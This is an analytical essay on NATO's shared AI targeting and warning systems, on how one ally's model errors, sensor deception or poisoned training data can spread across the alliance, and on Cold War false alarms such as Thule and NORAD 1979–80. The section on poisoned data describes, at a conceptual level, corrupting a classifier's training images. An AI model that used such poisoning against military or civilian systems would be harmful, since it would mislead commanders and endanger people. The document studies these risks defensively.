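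Every member has access to Maven, but some do not want to depend on it. France tested its own AI-powered command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise in 2026. A French general quoted by AFCEA asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" or look for other solutions. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years. The French and Dutch positions reflect a wider European worry about dependence on American systems. A second system could also provide a check on Maven, as long as its operators did not feed it the same labels.

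### From a national sensor to a target list

Suppose a member state's drone films a column of vehicles. The video is first held in a national system that the state controls. The state can keep the video, share it with allies, or share only a report identifying the vehicles.

AFCEA reports that engineers connected 15 systems to MSS NATO in less than a year. If one of those systems carries the report, the column can enter the common database without anyone retyping it. According to Rozouvan, David has said that the data sits on NATO's own servers and that the software complies with STANAG 4774, which sets the format of confidentiality labels, and STANAG 4778, which sets how to attach them to data. Together with controls on each user's access, these standards could let a state enforce some caveats in software. A confidentiality label limits who may see the report but does not show how likely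 the report is to be right.

Users may then open the report in one of the more than 50 applications that NATO has built on the system. An application could combine the report with others, filter it or summarise it. Each step could make the report more useful but could also remove a detail that a sceptical analyst would want, such as the fact that only one drone saw the column.

Public information about the last stage is general. Under NATO's published targeting doctrine, staff nominate targets and check them against intelligence, the law and the rules for using force, and a commander approves a prioritised list. NATO has not publicly explained which of these tasks MSS NATO performs, or whether an officer can trace a listed target back to the original sensor. It is also unclear what happens when the state that supplied a report corrects it. If the correction reaches the database but not a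 target list that staff have already copied from it, other allies could still act on the old label.

Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting commander of the US Army in Europe and Africa, said in December 2026 that AI had cut some targeting work from days or weeks to minutes, as DeCamp reports. Brigadier General Stephen Carpenter, who commands the army's long-range fire in Europe, said his forces would need to handle 1,500 targets a day, too many for human analysts alone.

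That is about one target a minute, day and night. If preparing each target took an analyst two eight-hour days, the work would require 3,000 analysts. If software prepared the targets and a person spent ten minutes checking each one, about 31 people could do it on eight-hour shifts. People can check targets at this pace only if each check is brief, and ten minutes may not be enough to discover that an apparent rocket launcher is a bridging truck.

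### The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative

NATO wants to connect sensors and weapons more directly along its border with Russia and Belarus. In July 2026 the German tabloid BILD obtained internal documents about this plan, the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI). According to *NATO's AI 'Kill Web' on its eastern flank* (Stanciuc, 2026), the documents describe a "Kill Web" of satellites, drones, radars, ground sensors and cameras from Finland to Romania. If one part fails, another takes over. Until now, a drone would report a possible target to a headquarters, where analysts checked it before passing down an order to fire. EFDI's planners want to shorten that process.

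According to Nasha Niva, a Belarusian news outlet that also reported on the documents, AI would analyse the data and help assess what Russian commanders might do next. EFDI would therefore provide early warning as well as targeting, like the system in the invented case. The outlet also reported that every NATO member would receive all data and analysis at the same time.

Much of the plan was already public. Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, who led the development of EFDI for the US Army in Europe, described it in *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (Manea, 2026). His version differs from the leaked one on who controls the data. He said each country would keep its data in its own cloud. One country could detect a threat and pass the information to a second country, which would attack the threat. Norrie likewise promised that "every nation keeps ownership and control of its own data".

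Both versions could be true if each state chooses what to release and everything it releases goes to all the others. But a state could then keep its video and release only the label. Its partners would all receive the warning at once, but none could check the identification for itself.

Rosenberg also explained why the planners want early warning. In 2022 Russia assembled between 150,000 and 190,000 soldiers near Ukraine under cover of exercises. He expects Russia would try to seize a piece of NATO territory before the allies could agree on a response. Planners with that attack in mind have good reason not to dismiss a large movement of vehicles as an exercise. But Russia also holds real exercises, and a system that is quick to recognise a disguised attack may also mistake a real exercise for one.

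#### What exists and what is planned

By early December 2026, the military had fielded only parts of EFDI. Rosenberg said countries including Poland and Romania already had MEROPS, an American system that sends small drones to intercept other drones. Poland and the Baltic states were also building defences and placing sensors along the border. These measures are useful on their own, but they do not prove that the common network works.

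Other parts have been through trials. In November 2025, ASDNews (2025) published a company's account of Digital Shield 1.0, a demonstration of connected air defences on the eastern flank. The demonstration left automated data fusion, in which software merges reports from different sensors, to later rounds. According to Ruitenberg (2026), in *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’*, German forces tested ground robots and drone defences in Lithuania in September 2025, and a trial in Finland that December focused on connections between systems. In May 2026, Latvian troops connected sensors to weapons, but only within their own country.

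Passing target data across a border was still a plan when Rozouvan's *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test* appeared. Brigadier Chris Gent of NATO's Allied Land Command hoped to test it between at least two countries by the end of 2026. He gave the example of an acoustic sensor that picks up a drone in one member's airspace. Engineers must decide how to handle the raw sound, process it, pass the result to a neighbour and make sure the neighbour can respond in time. Gent said they wanted to shorten these steps and use more AI, and that they were integrating large language models, the type of AI that powers chatbots. The digital network for sharing the data was still "in design and development".

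Adamowski (2026), in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*, reports that Allied Land Command now aims for an initial ability to counter drones in 2027. Teige (2026), in *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense*, adds that Latvia is one of eight countries in the first group and that the developers have completed a milestone for the common platform. Europe has other projects too, including one led by the French company Thales, which Ruitenberg (2026) describes in *EU project to link battlefield sensors advances after 8-nation live test*.

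AI is a confirmed part of EFDI's design, but its use in a working cross-border network is still only planned. EFDI's connection with MSS NATO has been reported but not confirmed. OECD's *NATO Develops AI-Driven 'Kill Web' for Eastern Flank Defense* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, names Palantir's software as one component, but Gent and Rosenberg both described a separate "data backbone".

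#### Who may fire

EFDI's designers also want to share some authority to act. Gent told Ruitenberg that sensors in different countries should be able to "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries". An effector is a weapon or another means of stopping a target, such as a jammer. He also said NATO members differ in how much they allow autonomous sensors to set off weapons, so engineers could finish the connection before governments agree on how to use it.

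The consequences of an error depend on the target. If a Latvian sensor error leads a neighbour to shoot down a harmless drone over NATO territory, the result is probably an embarrassment, or an accident if the wreckage hits someone. A mistaken strike on vehicles inside Russia could start a war. The goal for 2027 concerns drones, so the first version of EFDI is much less dangerous than the phrase "Kill Web" suggests.

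The full plan goes further. Rosenberg described a zone where unmanned systems would detect Russian forces and begin to disrupt them, before long-range weapons destroyed the rest. Norrie said the army's exercises from 2027 would include "autonomous kill webs", in which satellites detect targets, ground robots and tethered drones locate them, and strike drones destroy them. Neither officer said that NATO would let one country's software trigger another country's long-range strike without a human decision, but the plan would bring the sensors and weapons for such a strike into one network.

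### The rules that Lynch found missing

Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine and senior NATO intelligence official, told a conference in Colorado on 4 May 2026 that the 32 allies shared commercial intelligence, such as satellite images from private companies, through exceptions and workarounds (Wentling, 2026, *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*). He said they needed new policies on using data, guides to classification, contract frameworks and rules on who may receive what.

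For information that AI has processed, Lynch said the allies would also have to settle which country's or company's model to rely on, what data it learned from and which assumptions its makers had written down. They would need to agree on the context and the confidence threshold too. A confidence threshold is the score a result must reach before the software reports it.

Suppose the classifier in the invented case gives the trucks a score of 0.72 for "rocket launcher". Using the same video and the same model, a state with a threshold of 0.6 would warn of forty rocket launchers, while a state with a threshold of 0.8 would report forty unidentified vehicles. A partner who receives only the label cannot tell that a stricter threshold would have removed it.

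Lynch's remarks are good evidence of a gap in the alliance as a whole, because he is responsible for intelligence at NATO and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. They do not show that MSS NATO lacks such rules internally, since he was not talking about that system. He preferred a single AI model and interface for all the allies and their commercial partners. That would settle whose model to use and make it easier to agree on a threshold, but it would also remove the chance that another ally's different model might recognise the bridging trucks.

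NATO has hundreds of agreements on common standards in areas such as air defence and data formats, and Lynch thought it could write rules for AI too. He expected the next few years to determine whether it would do so before or after the technology outpaced the alliance. The first eight countries in EFDI are due to start using their shared counter-drone system in 2027.

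## How does one partner's error reach the others?

When the first eight countries in EFDI connect their systems, each will receive its partners' mistakes in the same format as correct reports. Some of these mistakes will have been in the software for years. Others will start at a sensor during a crisis or appear as a report passes between headquarters.

### Mistakes in the model

A classifier learns from images that people have labelled. Suppose the border state's analysts labelled several hundred images of bridging trucks as rocket launchers, since both are long, heavy vehicles with equipment folded on top. A model trained on those images would probably repeat the mistake, and so would every copy of it. Each ally would then get the wrong label from its own drones, even if nobody had sent it a bad report. Correcting the labels would not help until engineers had retrained the model and every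 ally had installed the new version.

In the 2003 Iraq war, a Patriot air-defence battery accidentally shot down a British Tornado aircraft. *Algorithmic Fratricide*, a 2025 opinion article in Small Wars Journal, argues that the fault lay in that one battery, whereas today a fault in an AI model would recur at every site running it. That probably exaggerates the change, since batteries of one type also share software. But an alliance-wide model could spread a fault to countries whose equipment used to have nothing in common.

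Training data can also have gaps. The article describes a hypothetical model trained on images that show Soviet-built T-72 tanks only in enemy hands, so the model labels an ally's T-72 as hostile with 89 per cent confidence. That figure reflects how well the tank matches the training images, and may have little to do with the chance that the tank is hostile.

A model can also fail when it is used in a new setting. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. Software trained on images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) adds that military models mostly learn from synthetic data or earlier wars, which may not resemble the next war.

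Test results can hide this weakness. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten different models to identify land cover in one aerial image of farmland. When they scattered the test pixels among the training pixels, the models averaged 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they kept the two groups apart, the average fell to 0.78, although every pixel came from the same farmland. Using a model in a different country is a much bigger change, so an ally that relies on a partner's test results needs to know where the test images came from.

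### Deception and poisoned data

An adversary can also cause errors on purpose. Kunertova's report, which the Atlantic Council prepared with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, describes false signals and optical illusions that mislead a sensor. If several allies rely on that sensor, the same deception misleads all of them.

The experts whom Kunertova consulted thought an adversary would most likely try to blind surveillance sensors. This would more often hide a real attack than create a false alarm, but it could still contribute to a mistaken war if the blinded sensor would have corrected a wrong label. Kunertova also warns that staff may struggle to distinguish interference from an ordinary breakdown. During a crisis, they could mistake a camera failure for the start of an attack.

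Data poisoning means inserting false data into a system or corrupting the data it already holds. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg cites an experiment in which researchers poisoned the data of a program that reads street signs, so that it mistook stop signs for speed limit signs. A rival could poison military images in the same way, making a target recognition system miss military targets or label civilian buildings as military ones.

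Lin-Greenberg argues that alliances are especially exposed because several states supply the data. Some members protect their networks less carefully than others, and a rival can choose the easiest one to enter. Flawed data from that member can then affect operations across the alliance. The street-sign experiment shows that poisoning works on a small research model, but not how easily an attacker could get false images past a military's own checks. By Lin-Greenberg's argument, though, the attacker needs only one member with poor checks.

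### A report that comes back

An error can seem more credible as allies repeat it. Suppose the border state tells the host state that it has found forty rocket launchers. The host state puts this in its daily intelligence summary without naming the source. A third ally repeats the summary, and the border state's commander then reads that "allied intelligence" has also found rocket launchers. He takes this as confirmation, although it is his own report.

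Engineers who combine data from many sensors know this problem well. Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, call it "rumor propagation" or "double counting". According to *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019), a network that doesn't account for information its members already share forms overconfident and wrong beliefs.

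One remedy is to record the origin of every item, so that a receiving system can recognise its own data. This is fairly straightforward when only one path connects any two members, or when every member exchanges data directly with every other. Secrecy is a further difficulty for alliances. Lin-Greenberg notes that states often share only finished intelligence, such as briefings and reports, and leave out technical details that could reveal the source. Protecting a source can therefore remove the evidence that two reports have the same origin.

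Another remedy is to assume that any two reports might overlap and combine them cautiously. This prevents false confidence, but Funk and colleagues point out that the usual method is often too cautious. In a warning system, it would give too little weight to a second report that was independent.

### Why most warnings of rare events are false

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

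The denominator, P(alarm), includes both real and false alarms. When attacks are very rare, quiet periods outnumber them so heavily that most alarms are false, even from an accurate system.

In an illustrative case, the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack every 270 years. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in every 1,000 days without an attack, or about once every three years.

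In 100 million such periods, there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990. It would also raise false alarms in about 100,000 of the 99,999,000 quiet periods. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore 990 ÷ (990 + 100,000), or about 1 per cent.

Suppose a second ally's system also raises an alarm, and both systems detect a real attack 98 per cent of the time. Both sound in 980 of the 1,000 attacks. If their false alarms are independent, both sound falsely in only one quiet period in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), or about 100 times in all. When both sound, the chance of a real attack is 980 ÷ (980 + 100), or about 91 per cent.

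But suppose the second system repeats half of the first's false alarms, perhaps because both use the same classifier. Both then give a false alarm together about 50,000 times, so when both sound an alarm, the chance of a real attack is 980 ÷ (980 + 50,000), or about 2 per cent. The table adds two more cases.

| What the commander has | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
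| One alarm | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Two alarms, 1 in 100 false alarms shared | 980 | 1,000 | 49% |
| Two alarms, half of false alarms shared | 980 | 50,000 | 2% |
| One alarm that comes back through an ally | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |

Even a small overlap between two systems' errors makes a second alarm much weaker confirmation. If the second system repeats one in a hundred of the first system's false alarms, two alarms mean only about a 50 per cent chance of a real attack. The commander sees two alarms in every case except the first. If a report comes back to him through an ally and he mistakes it for an independent one, he will be about 91 per cent sure of an attack when he should be 1 per cent sure. If it comes back again through another ally, the same mistake will make him 99.99 per cent sure.

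The calculation is less reassuring in a crisis, when an attack is more likely. If the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 100 and nothing else changes, a single alarm means a 91 per cent chance that the attack is real, and a commander would be right to take it very seriously. But false alarms probably become more common too, because both sides are moving troops and holding exercises. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 20, the same alarm means only a 17 per cent chance. A commander would need to know both the chance of an attack and the false-alarm rate, and there may be no data for estimating either in an unprecedented crisis.

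### How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

Most of the recent research on shared errors concerns language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. Allies that each buy the best available model may therefore end up with systems that make similar mistakes.

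Taking a vote among models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90 per cent. On 98 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the others often outvoted it.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept one is

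p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates of 10 and 5 per cent and their errors are independent, both would be wrong 0.5 per cent of the time. If the better model erred only when the other did, both would be wrong 5 per cent of the time, ten times as often.

They then tested 15 models from five families. Under one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. Under another method, that rate rose slightly. One reason is that each model made many errors, so two models would often have been wrong together by chance.

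For rare alarms, the correlation matters far more. If two systems each have a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, chance alone produces one joint false alarm in a million periods, while a correlation of 0.26 produces about 260. If both systems raised an alarm, the chance of a real attack would be 3.6 per cent at that correlation, compared with 2.7 per cent at a correlation of 0.36. A figure from language models is not a sound basis for predicting how a missile warning system will behave, but the formula applies to any pair of systems. It suggests that a moderately different second system would add little, and that the allies would need one whose false alarms were almost independent of the first system's.

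Tests on pairs of systems can also miss the worst case, in which every system fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. That share amounts to only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, an alliance that compared its members' systems two at a time might badly underestimate the risk of them all failing together.

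Forecasting is closer to the work of an early warning analyst. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three allies each asked a different one of these models whether an exercise was cover for an attack, they would learn little more than by asking one model.

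### From language models to sensors

These findings do not automatically apply to other types of military AI. *Stop Saying “AI”* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one type may not hold for another. A program that finds vehicles in radar data has little in common with a chatbot that answers questions about law.

Research on images is closer to the invented case. Faghih and colleagues found that their ten models, which ranged from simple statistical methods to modern neural networks, misclassified largely the same pixels. On average, two models' errors overlapped by 47 per cent. All ten misclassified the same 1,156 pixels in every training run. In one run, most of the errors common to all ten were the same confusion between two types of land cover. The researchers concluded that the data were too ambiguous for any of the models to tell the two apart reliably. They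 studied one piece of farmland, and the overlap could differ elsewhere.

*HiBug2* (2025) reports a similar pattern in four programs of different design that detect cars and pedestrians in street images. On average, 86 per cent of the groups of images on which they did worst were the same, probably because those images were difficult.

So two allies that run different classifiers on the same drone video should expect many of the same errors. On a dark road, the video may not contain enough detail to tell a folded bridge from a rocket launcher. Another model cannot recover that detail, but a different type of sensor might capture it. Snow or smoke that confuses a camera may have little effect on radar, and a person on the ground could check directly. None of these studies compared a camera with a radar or an infrared satellite, so they do not show how independent their errors would be.

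Even independent sensors might only establish what the vehicles were. As with China's exercises around Taiwan, they might not reveal what the adversary intended.

### The case for pooling

Pooling sensors can also prevent errors. More images generally make a model more accurate, and one country's radar can expose a fault in another's, as in the missile-warning exchange between Japan, South Korea and the United States.

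Pooling sensors can bring a large benefit if they are independent. Suppose three sensors each have the detection and false-alarm rates used above, and the system warns only when at least two agree. False alarms fall from 1 in 1,000 periods to about 3 in a million, while detection rises from 99 to 99.97 per cent. Pooling improves both rates, whereas a state that relied on one sensor would have to accept more missed attacks to get fewer false alarms.

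Requiring two systems to agree before warning reduces false alarms even when some of their errors overlap. If half of each system's false alarms are shared, the allies will have half as many as they would with one system. But each remaining false alarm will appear to be confirmed, so people are more likely to believe it. If the allies instead choose to warn whenever either system sounds an alarm, they will miss fewer attacks but have more false alarms than either system would produce alone.

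In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend common algorithms more generally, mainly with examples from hiring. They accept that if many employers use one algorithm that is only as good as each of those it replaces, they lose the benefit of combining different judgements. But they show that a common system that combines the results of all the separate algorithms can do at least as well as separate ones, and often better, though they are unsure whether it would be practical to build. They also suggest that problems may be easier to find and correct when everyone depends on one algorithm.

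NATO could apply this idea by running several members' classifiers inside one shared system and showing users where they disagree. This would preserve differences between the classifiers that would be lost with the single model Major General Lynch prefers. But it could not make the classifiers differ if they were already alike, and the vote on Colombian law shows that a simple majority can outvote a correct answer.

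### One system or thirty-two?

Suppose each of NATO's 32 members has a separate warning system with a 1 per cent chance of a serious error in any year, and that the errors are independent. The chance that at least one system errs in a given year is 1 − 0.99³², or about 27.5 per cent. If the members replace them with one common system that also has a 1 per cent chance of error, the alliance will have a serious error about once a century instead of once every three or four years.

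An error in the common system misleads all 32 governments. The average number misled per year is 0.32 with either a common system or separate ones, but a common system has a 1 per cent chance each year of misleading all of them together. With separate systems, the chance that three or more are misled in the same year is about 0.4 per cent, and the governments that were not misled can usually tell the others that something is wrong.

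Whether this makes war more likely depends on how well the other governments can restrain a misled one. Suppose that a misled government has a 10 per cent chance of opening fire and that each government decides independently. If allies do nothing to restrain each other, the chance that at least one government fires in a given year is about 3.2 per cent with separate systems and slightly under 1 per cent with a shared one. Separate systems are safer only if allies with a correct picture prevent more than about 69 per cent of the mistaken attacks. Allies might manage this over several days, just as South Korea had time to argue with the United States, but it would be much harder in the ten minutes that the border state's commander had.

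The comparison also assumes that the common system is no more likely to err than a national one. It could be less likely to err, because 32 countries can afford more testing than one, but it also takes in data from all of them. Suppose an adversary has a 1 per cent chance each year of getting poisoned data past each member's defences, and one success is enough to corrupt the common system. The system's yearly chance of a serious error from this cause alone is then about 27.5 per cent. The alliance would have errors as often as it did with separate systems, but every error would reach all 32 members. How close it came to this result would depend largely on whether the common system checked each member's data before using it or relied on the members to check their own.

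## What happened when earlier shared warnings and target lists were wrong?

Long before military software used machine learning, allies relied on shared radars, informants and target lists that were sometimes wrong. Records of those errors help show who else believed them, who checked, and whether an ally came closer to war.

### Thule, October 1960

In autumn 1960 the United States was bringing a new missile-warning radar into service at Thule in Greenland, the territory of its ally Denmark. The radar sent its warnings to NORAD, the American and Canadian command. On 5 October it indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty (Wright 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*). *Time* reported that more than a hundred unknown objects appeared to be crossing the pole towards the United States.

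The radar had detected the moon. Radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from a missile 4,000 kilometres away returns in about 0.03 seconds, but one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses, so its computer could match the old echo with a recent pulse and place the object much too close. The 99.9 per cent figure did not account for this error because the designers had overlooked the moon as a source of echoes.

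NORAD's deputy commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon of the Royal Canadian Air Force, was in charge that day because the American commander was away. In the version retold by Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, Slemon asked the intelligence chief where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York. Slemon reasoned that the Soviet Union would not bomb its own leader and called off the alert.

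Time's account of a television reconstruction credits "the NORAD commander" and gives another reason, that the computers could find no launch points for the objects and predicted no impact points. Both reasons may have mattered. Khrushchev's visit is well documented, but the conversation about it comes from later retellings. The main archival source is a formerly secret history, *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (Institute for Defense Analyses, 1975). *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), which includes extracts from that history, describes the false report less dramatically, as one that staff quickly understood to be wrong.

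If the usual version is right, Slemon, an allied officer, stopped the error within minutes by using a fact from outside the warning system. No second missile-warning radar was yet in service to check the warning from Thule. Slemon could intervene because he held a post in the joint command. The government in Ottawa would have had little time to do so.

### The test that reached three countries

By 1979 NORAD had satellites as well as radars, and computers distributed their data. On 9 November, test software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live warning display. The system then automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, as designed. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, explained this to President Carter in a memorandum filed as *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The warning therefore reached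 two allies before anyone had judged whether it was true.

Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites no launches. The command posts received some of that sensor data directly, so they did not depend on NORAD's summary. According to Brown, officials conclusively rejected the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* counts eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way.

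NORAD had already launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president. Gizmodo reports that some of the fighters were American and some Canadian. If so, an American computer error sent Canadian pilots into the air. Brown wrote that no American nuclear force had gone on higher alert. His memorandum does not mention any discussion with the Canadian or British government during the alarm.

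Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter five days later that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The following year, after more false alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw American forces go on alert might put their own forces on alert, starting a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, an American official could not promise that this would never happen.

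### The wrong digit

At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff could see no missiles, but bomber crews were soon starting their engines. SAC's screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's screens showed an attack too.

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated and traced the fault to an integrated circuit in the equipment that composed NORAD's messages (*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980). NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, and different command posts received different numbers. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could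 not see the mistake.

All the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of a real attack, and the posts were receiving different warnings. The airborne command post for the Pacific took off anyway. On 6 June NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault and reproduced the false warning, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

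NORAD's test message also went continuously to the Canadian military headquarters in Ottawa. Hart and Goldwater do not record whether any false 2s appeared there or how Canada responded. They describe direct feeds from some sensors to American command posts, but none to Ottawa. A Canadian officer who saw a 2 would probably have had to ask NORAD whether it was real, but NORAD could not see what it had sent. After the incident, NORAD changed the format of the test message and installed a display of its outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

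The date of one famous story about these alarms is uncertain. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning with news of 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. One minute before he meant to call the president, he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979 when it published the documents in 2012. But the November alarm came shortly before 9 a.m., according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, and the Arms Control Association now dates the call to 3 June 1980. A 3 a.m. call fits June better, and so does the number 2,200, which could have come from a circuit that turned zeros into 2s.

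Two more alarms in this period were serious enough to bring senior officers into a conference. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling piece of a rocket for a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, received a call at four in the morning and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The second alarm came in March 1980, when a Soviet submarine exercise involved real missiles but their destination was misjudged. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the area one missile might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

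Brown and the two senators thought people had corrected the machines' errors, as they were supposed to. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who was less reassured, argued that the same alarms could have had worse results during a crisis or a Soviet missile test, and that officials preferred to blame a cheap circuit rather than the system's design.

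### What the false-alarm counts measure

The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, counted 20,784 false indications of missile attack from 1977 to 1984. More than 5 per cent were serious enough for a second look, according to a note in *Let's go No-LOW*. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) gives another often-quoted figure for the same years, 1,152 false alarms.

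The two totals appear to count different things. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by an American naval officer, gives NORAD's yearly figures for all but the last of these years.

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
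| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

If there were 2,988 routine conferences and 153 possible threats in 1984, the totals for these seven years would be 20,784 and 1,152. Both 1984 figures are plausible, so the larger total most likely counts routine conferences and the smaller one possible threats.

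Neither figure is a count of near-disasters. Duty officers held a routine conference whenever a sensor picked up something that resembled a launch but posed no threat, or when staff adjusted a sensor. A real missile test could lead to a conference on a possible threat, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* described such calls in 1985 as a normal response to foreign launches. Only six alarms in seven years led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None led to the next stage, a missile attack conference with the president.

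The number of possible threats rose sixfold between 1977 and 1983, but the danger may not have increased. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new rules about when to hold a conference. The totals also leave out errors, and NORAD kept no record of false messages from its own computers before June 1980. Its spokesmen could only estimate that these messages occurred two or three times a year.

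Marsh took the six serious alarms as roughly one a year and asked how long it would be before one caused a war. If the president fired missiles after a warning from a single type of sensor, the wait might be as short as a year. If he waited until both satellites and radar showed an attack, two false alarms would have to occur within 27 minutes of each other. At one alarm a year, the chance of that is 27 ÷ 525,600, or about 0.00005, so the expected wait is about 19,467 years. The estimate assumes that the alarms are independent and arrive at the same rate in a crisis as in peacetime.

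The second assumption is doubtful. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites research by Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, on how NORAD weighed evidence. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence about Soviet intentions, and any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to war, so a false alarm from a single type of sensor could have been enough to reach high confidence. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. At Thule, as the story goes, Slemon's intelligence pointed towards peace, but the same question might have had a different answer during the Cuban missile crisis in the autumn of 1962.

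### RYaN and the allies who supplied the signs

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began a worldwide search for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. It called the programme RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad looked for indicators such as lights burning late in defence ministries and unusual activity at blood banks.

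The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American power, based on about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an American review body, described the model in a 1990 report that the government released in 2015. The model set American power at 100 and reportedly put Soviet power at 45 by 1984. People had chosen the items and weights, so this was not machine learning, but it still expressed Soviet fears as a precise number.

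Allied services supplied some of the observations. East German files that historians published after the Cold War include a KGB catalogue of 292 indicators from 1984. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote in his memoirs that he found the work a "burdensome waste of time" but that orders from above were not open to discussion. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described a similar problem among Soviet officers. Because Moscow had asked for alarming signs, they reported ones they did not believe, and these reports then seemed to confirm Moscow's suspicions.

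In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness, which would have made both countries likely targets if the Americans had responded in kind. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, advised against raising the Western alert. The 1990 report called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because he did not know how worried the Soviets might be.

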